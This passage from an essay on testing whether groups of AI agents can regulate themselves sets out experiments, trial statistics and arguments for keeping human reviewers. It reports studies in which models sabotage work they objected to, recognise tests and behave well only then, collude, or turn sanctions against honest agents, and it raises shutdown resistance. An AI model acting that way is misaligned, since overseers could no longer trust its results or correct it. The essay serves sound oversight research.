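In some ways, self-regulation is harder to rely on for AI systems than for these human groups. INPO, like Ostrom's villages, could influence people because they cared about their standing among their peers, but an AI agent may not care about this. Nuclear companies also shared part of the public's interest, since an accident would have ruined them too, but AI systems may not share that interest.

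The nuclear and chemical industries set up their self-regulation programmes after a disaster had shown them the danger, and then had years to improve those programmes. With AI, there may be less time to learn from the first serious failure, because agents can act within seconds and every copy of a model has the same faults.

In other respects AI systems could be easier to check than companies. A developer can put an AI checker through the same situation a thousand times, with and without pressure to approve, and count how often it reports the fault. Boeing's managers could not repeat the events of 2012 to see whether their engineers would speak up under less pressure. Developers can also record every action an agent takes and correct all copies of a model at once, while the chemical industry had to persuade its companies one by one.

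An AI checker also has no income or career to protect, which removes one of the pressures on Boeing's authorised employees. But the conflict of interest returns in another form if the company seeking approval also trains the checker and can replace it with a more lenient one. To avoid this, someone outside the company would have to choose the checker, or at least test it.

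## Evidence for a self-regulation claim and how to test it

Repeating a crisis a thousand times with AI agents is a useful test of a self-regulation claim only if some result would count against the claim, and many such claims are too vague for any result to do so.

### What a claim has to specify

Ecologists had the same trouble with the word "stability". Grimm and Wissel (1997), in *Babel, or the ecological stability discussions*, collected 163 definitions of 70 stability concepts and concluded that the general term was too ambiguous to use. Stability can mean that a system hardly changes, that it returns to an earlier state after a disturbance, or only that it continues to exist. They recommended naming the variable, the level of description, the reference state, the disturbance, and the scales of space and time when describing a system as stable.

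The table adapts their checklist to AI agents and applies it to a typical vague claim and to a version that someone could refute.

| What to specify | "The system will balance in the long run" | A claim that could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated variable | Unclear | Share of refund decisions that are wrong |
| Set point, and who chose it | None | At most 2%, chosen by the shop |
| Sensing and correcting | None | Agents read samples of each other's decisions and can vote to suspend an agent |
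| Disturbances covered | All of them, apparently | Three of the agents start approving every fraudulent claim |
| Time to recover | No limit | 3,000 decisions |
| Scale | Any | 12 agents in one shop |

The second claim is that if three of a shop's 12 refund agents start approving every fraudulent request, the group will bring its error rate back to 2% or less within 3,000 decisions, without outside help, at least 90% of the time.

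No result could refute the vague version of the claim. If the agents still approve fraud after a year, a supporter can reply that the long run has not arrived yet. The word "balance" is just as flexible. Simberloff (2014), in *The "Balance of Nature"*, writes that the early Greeks believed gods maintained nature's balance with the help of human prayers, while people after Darwin thought it arose by natural selection and was fragile.

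A self-regulation claim should include the set point because bad states can also be hard to shift. *From Metaphor to Measurement* (Carpenter, Walker and colleagues, 2001) gives polluted water supplies and dictatorships as examples of highly resilient states. It also notes that a region may survive a drought only because the government sends in resources. Refund agents could also look self-regulating if the shop's staff quietly reversed the worst refunds every evening, so the claim has to exclude outside help.

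### Disturb the system and time its recovery

The most direct test of self-regulation is to push the system out of range and see whether it comes back:

1. Let the group run undisturbed and record how much the regulated variable normally fluctuates.
2. Introduce the disturbance at a known moment.
3. Record when performance starts to fall, when the damage is greatest and when the recovery ends. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) uses these three points to describe a recovery.
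4. Repeat with larger disturbances until the group no longer recovers.
5. Repeat the original disturbance some weeks later and compare the recovery times.

Carpenter and colleagues' work on lakes is a good reason not to skip the last step. Phosphorus from farms washes into a lake and builds up in the sediment. The water can stay clear for years, but a smaller and smaller extra dose is enough to turn it murky, and it then stays murky. Agents with long memories might deteriorate in a similar way, passing the same test several times while they develop bad habits.

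A quick recovery is desirable only if the group returns to a desirable state. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026), researchers repeatedly added unrelated text to the prompts of interacting language models over 200 rounds. Each time, the models' output changed briefly, then went back to having little variety. This result would score well if judged only by the timing test.

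### Keep measuring but stop correcting

To find out whether agents need a supervisor, researchers can randomly assign similar groups of agents to two conditions. All the groups do the same work, and researchers measure them the same way. In one condition a supervisor overrules bad decisions and suspends bad agents, while in the other nobody acts on the measurements. The two-firm market experiment had an ungoverned condition like the second one.

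*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends a cautious way to compare such conditions. Suppose the harm rate is probably between 0.5% and 2% with the supervisor, and between 3% and 7% without. A cautious estimate of the supervisor's benefit compares the highest plausible rate with it (2%) to the lowest plausible rate without it (3%), a reduction of only a third. An equally cautious case for removing the supervisor would compare the lowest plausible rate with it (0.5%) to the highest without it (7%).

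Measurement can change agents' behaviour. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, had 12 agents play a public goods game in groups of four, contributing up to 10 tokens each per round. In some conditions, they also asked each agent privately what members typically gave and what they ought to give. This alone raised the average contribution by 0.58 to 1.39 tokens across four small models. The agents' answers were included in their later prompts, so the questions also served as reminders. Researchers can avoid this by hiding their measurements from the agents.

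Anagnou and Salge propose rerunning the Claude town without rewards or punishments among the agents, which would test the claimed mechanism. They note that norms can outlast the sanctions that established them, so order that survives the rerun could still have needed sanctions to form. Some groups should therefore have no sanctions from the start.

### Introduce agents that defect

Self-regulation has to work even when some members resist it. To test this, researchers can secretly instruct one agent to cheat, then two, and so on until the group no longer recovers. *SODE* (2026) instead varies the share of steady cooperators, setting it at 0%, 40% or 100% in societies of five agents. It records the round in which each agent first betrays each of the others. If the first betrayal comes earlier in each new game, cooperation is unravelling, even if most moves are still friendly.

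The defectors should also use different methods. One might cheat openly, another might behave well until the others trust it, and a third might file false complaints against honest agents. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues in which agents could punish both cheats and agents that failed to punish cheats. When the researchers told the agents to be highly bold and vengeful, in two of ten runs nearly all the agents cheated and punished the few that tried to stop the cheating. So a test should check whether defectors can turn the sanctions against honest members.

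Muralidharan and colleagues replaced four of their 12 agents with adversarial ones and followed the groups for five more rounds. The agents' stated expectations recovered faster than their contributions, so a researcher relying on the agents' reports would have concluded too early that the groups had recovered.

### Replace diverse models with copies

When a claim depends on diversity, researchers can give the same task to mixed groups of models and to groups made up of copies of one model. A mixed group of models A, B and C needs three comparison groups, one for each model, because otherwise a good result might be due to one strong member. They should also plant faults that fool one model but not the others, since diversity ought to help most with these. If the mixed groups miss as many of these faults as the groups of copies do on average, that counts against the claim.

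Lee's simulated markets followed roughly this design, and mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion. Akkil and colleagues' mixed town suggests that researchers also cannot predict how a mixed group will behave by averaging results from separate groups.

### Repeat at rising capability and scale

A finding about a dozen small agents may not hold for thousands of capable ones. Researchers can repeat each test with every new model and with, say, 12, 120 and 1,200 agents, and look for a trend in the recovery times. If recovery gets slower as the agents get more capable, that is a good reason to stop, but the next model could behave differently even if no such slowdown appears.

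Adding agents can change the kind of result as well as its size. Anagnou and Salge summarise a follow-up to the naming game in which small populations settled on different words in different runs. Above a certain population size, every population that reached agreement settled on the same word. This threshold ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words, so an experiment with 24 agents could easily have been too small to show the change.

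Results do not carry over reliably between models either. Anagnou and Salge describe another experiment, by Vallinder and Hughes, in which agents decided how much to give each other. Only the better-performing half of each generation survived to advise the next. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined among copies of GPT-4o.

Long runs at large scale are expensive, but some early warning may be possible. The five towns that Akkil and colleagues ran for 15 days had visibly diverged within the first week.

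### A complete experiment

The claim about refund agents could be tested like this:

1. Researchers build 87 identical simulated shops. In each, one refund claim in five is fraudulent, and the researchers know which ones. Twelve agents share the work equally and normally get 1% of decisions wrong.
2. They assign 29 shops at random to each of three conditions. In the peer condition, agents read samples of each other's decisions and can vote to suspend an agent. In the control condition, they read and vote in the same way, but the votes have no effect. In the supervised condition, the votes also have no effect, but a human reviewer reads 5% of the decisions and can suspend agents.
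3. After 5,000 decisions, three agents in every shop start approving all fraudulent claims.
4. Each shop runs for another 10,000 decisions, and the researchers count the wrong ones in every block of 1,000. A shop has recovered if no block after the third contains more than 20.

The three defectors handle a quarter of the claims, and a fifth of those are fraudulent, so the rate of wrong decisions rises by about five percentage points, from 1% to 6%. A healthy shop makes about ten wrong decisions per block, so a limit of 20 allows for chance variation.

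Each shop counts as one trial, however many decisions its agents make, because those agents share a history. If all 29 shops in the peer condition recover, the researchers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 10%, and the claim passes. If seven or more fail, the result counts against the claim, because it would happen only about 2% of the time if the true failure rate were 10%. If between one and six fail, the researchers need more shops. They should publish these thresholds before they start, so that nobody can change them afterwards.

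If the control shops recovered just as often, the votes could not have caused the recoveries, and the explanation behind the claim would also be wrong.

Even if a perfect result showed that the agents regulate themselves as claimed, a shop could still have reason to keep its human reviewer. An unsupervised shop that takes the full 3,000 decisions to recover approves about 150 extra fraudulent claims. If the reviewer in the supervised condition usually suspended the defectors within 500 decisions, a supervised shop would approve only about 25.

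### How many clean trials are enough

Twenty-nine trials without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%, but disastrous failures need to be much rarer than that. If each trial independently fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n trials without a failure. For large n, the bound is about 3/n.

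| Clean independent trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 29 | 1 in 10 |
| 299 | 1 in 100 |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 |
| About 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

Even after 30,000 trials without a failure, a chain of shops that handles 10,000 refunds a day could still have a failure every day.

The trials also have to be independent, and agents that run on the same model or share a history are not. Researchers who study pupils in the same class have a similar problem. Their usual correction, which *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* explains, is to divide the number of trials by the design effect,

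1 + (m − 1) × ICC,

where m is the number of trials in each group and ICC is the correlation between trials in the same group. If all 30,000 trials form one group with a correlation of only 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 29,999 × 0.01 ≈ 301. That leaves about 100 effective trials, and the upper bound rises from 0.01% to about 3%.

This is an approximation, because the correction is designed for estimating averages, not for bounding failures that nobody has seen. But it shows how misleading a small correlation can be. If a failure normally happens once in 10,000 trials and the correlation is 0.01, then after one failure, another trial in the same group has about a 1% chance of failing, about 100 times the normal rate.

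The remedy is to test more groups, since extra trials in the same group add very little information. If the 30,000 trials came from 300 independent groups of 100, the design effect would be 1.99, leaving about 15,000 effective trials and an upper bound of about 1 in 5,000. This calculation requires the groups to be independent, and 300 groups of copies of one model might not be, because they might all fail in the same situation.

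Provoking failures can be far more efficient than waiting for them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, imagines a test that makes an unsafe system fail 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the question is whether a model's harm rate is 1 in 1,000 or half that, passing this test once is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean answers to ordinary prompts. Adding a well-chosen defector to a group could be such a test, but someone would first have to show that it separates good groups from bad ones.

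None of these figures cover situations that the trials left out. Testers can estimate the chance that the next session will contain a new kind of failure with a standard method, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If six kinds appeared once each in 3,000 sessions, that chance is about 0.2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops an upper bound for this chance that remains valid no matter when testers stop. The bound still depends on the test sessions resembling real use.

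### When agents recognise the test

That assumption fails if agents can tell a test from real work and behave differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of tests and real conversations and asked which were tests. It scored each model by how often it rated a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing would score 50%, but the models scored between 76% and 89%, and newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than their predecessors.

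A model may notice that it is being tested without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of six open models. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test prompts gave no sign that it suspected a test. Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model said so often that it was being tested.

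It is less clear how much recognition changes behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a simulated AI laboratory that was about to run an experiment the models had objected to. In 12 of 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that the situation might be a test. It secretly sabotaged the work in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to mean much.

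Recognising a test can also make a model's results look too bad, because the model may misbehave if it treats the situation as unreal. But for a claim that agents need no oversight, the greater danger is a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test. More tests of the same kind do not help detect this. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a group of agents is honest only in tests it recognises. Both this group and a truly honest one would pass every recognisable test, so after 30,000 clean results the chance is still 10%.

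Researchers have some partial remedies. They can measure how recognisable their tests are and report this with the results, as Li and colleagues recommend. Anagnou and Salge suggest replaying logs of real multi-agent systems with the agents' means of affecting each other cut off. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. This last method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers usually lack.

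### Someone has to keep looking

Suppose the refund agents pass every test and the shop wants to dismiss its reviewers. All the evidence for the agents came from people who watched their decisions and judged them against the right answers, which are two of the four functions of oversight. Once those people stop, the shop gets no new evidence, while its customers, the fraudsters and the models continue to change.

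Drug regulators have the same problem. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that a side effect may exist even if nobody had it during the trials. Regulators therefore use the 3/n rule to estimate how common it could be, and keep collecting reports after approving the drug.

A responsible experimenter also has to be ready to stop a dangerous run, so even the "unsupervised" groups in a safe experiment have an overseer who intervenes only in an emergency. If she never has to intervene, the experiment shows that the agents did not need her under those conditions, but not what they would have done if nobody had been able to stop them.

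This standard still allows people to stop checking some systems. Hardly anyone checks a pocket calculator's sums, which is reasonable because a calculator does the same thing every time and nobody is trying to trick it. AI agents need continued checking because developers regularly replace the models behind them and fraudsters look for whatever the agents fail to notice.

Continued observation need not take much time. Reviewers could check 300 randomly chosen refunds out of 10,000 each day in two and a half hours, at 30 seconds each. If they find no errors in a day, that limits the day's error rate to about 1%, and 100 such days limit the average over the whole period to about 1 in 10,000. These limits hold even if the agents' mistakes are correlated, because the reviewers choose each day's refunds at random. The result covers only decisions the agents have already made and mistakes the reviewers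 can recognise, but it would be good evidence that the shop can manage with less oversight.

### What can be tested now

Researchers can test parts of every mechanism in simulations or with small sums of money. Other questions are unsafe to settle by experiment, because the experiment itself would cause harm if the mechanism failed.

| Mechanism | What can be tested now | Present result | What cannot be tested safely |
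|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded goals | Train matching agents with and without set points and run both for a long time | No direct test; small models given such targets in a prompt sometimes overshot badly | Whether a very capable agent with bounded goals would accept shutdown if it could prevent it |
| Self-organised conventions | Which conventions form, and how many defectors overturn them | Agents agree, but not necessarily on anything useful | Whether a harmful convention among agents in critical services would correct itself |
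| Natural selection | Mixed populations in which simulated people control the resources | Cooperation rises with some models and falls with others | Releasing agents that copy themselves |
| Market competition | Whether buyers can detect hidden faults and change provider | A theorem for well-informed users; training to win over an audience often increased false claims | Leaving rare, catastrophic risks to customers' choices |
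| AI systems that check each other | Planted faults, with copies and with mixed models | Agents can drift into approving unsupported work; retraining helped | Whether systems far more capable than people would collude against them |
| Rules made by the agents | Shared resources, with and without the power to make laws | Laws may have helped Rehm's agents when fish were plentiful, but hardly when they were scarce | Giving agents power over people who cannot appeal |
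| Designed institutions | Enforcement switched on, off, and on again | Automatic penalties reduced market division while they were in force | Removing the emergency stop from agents that run essential services |
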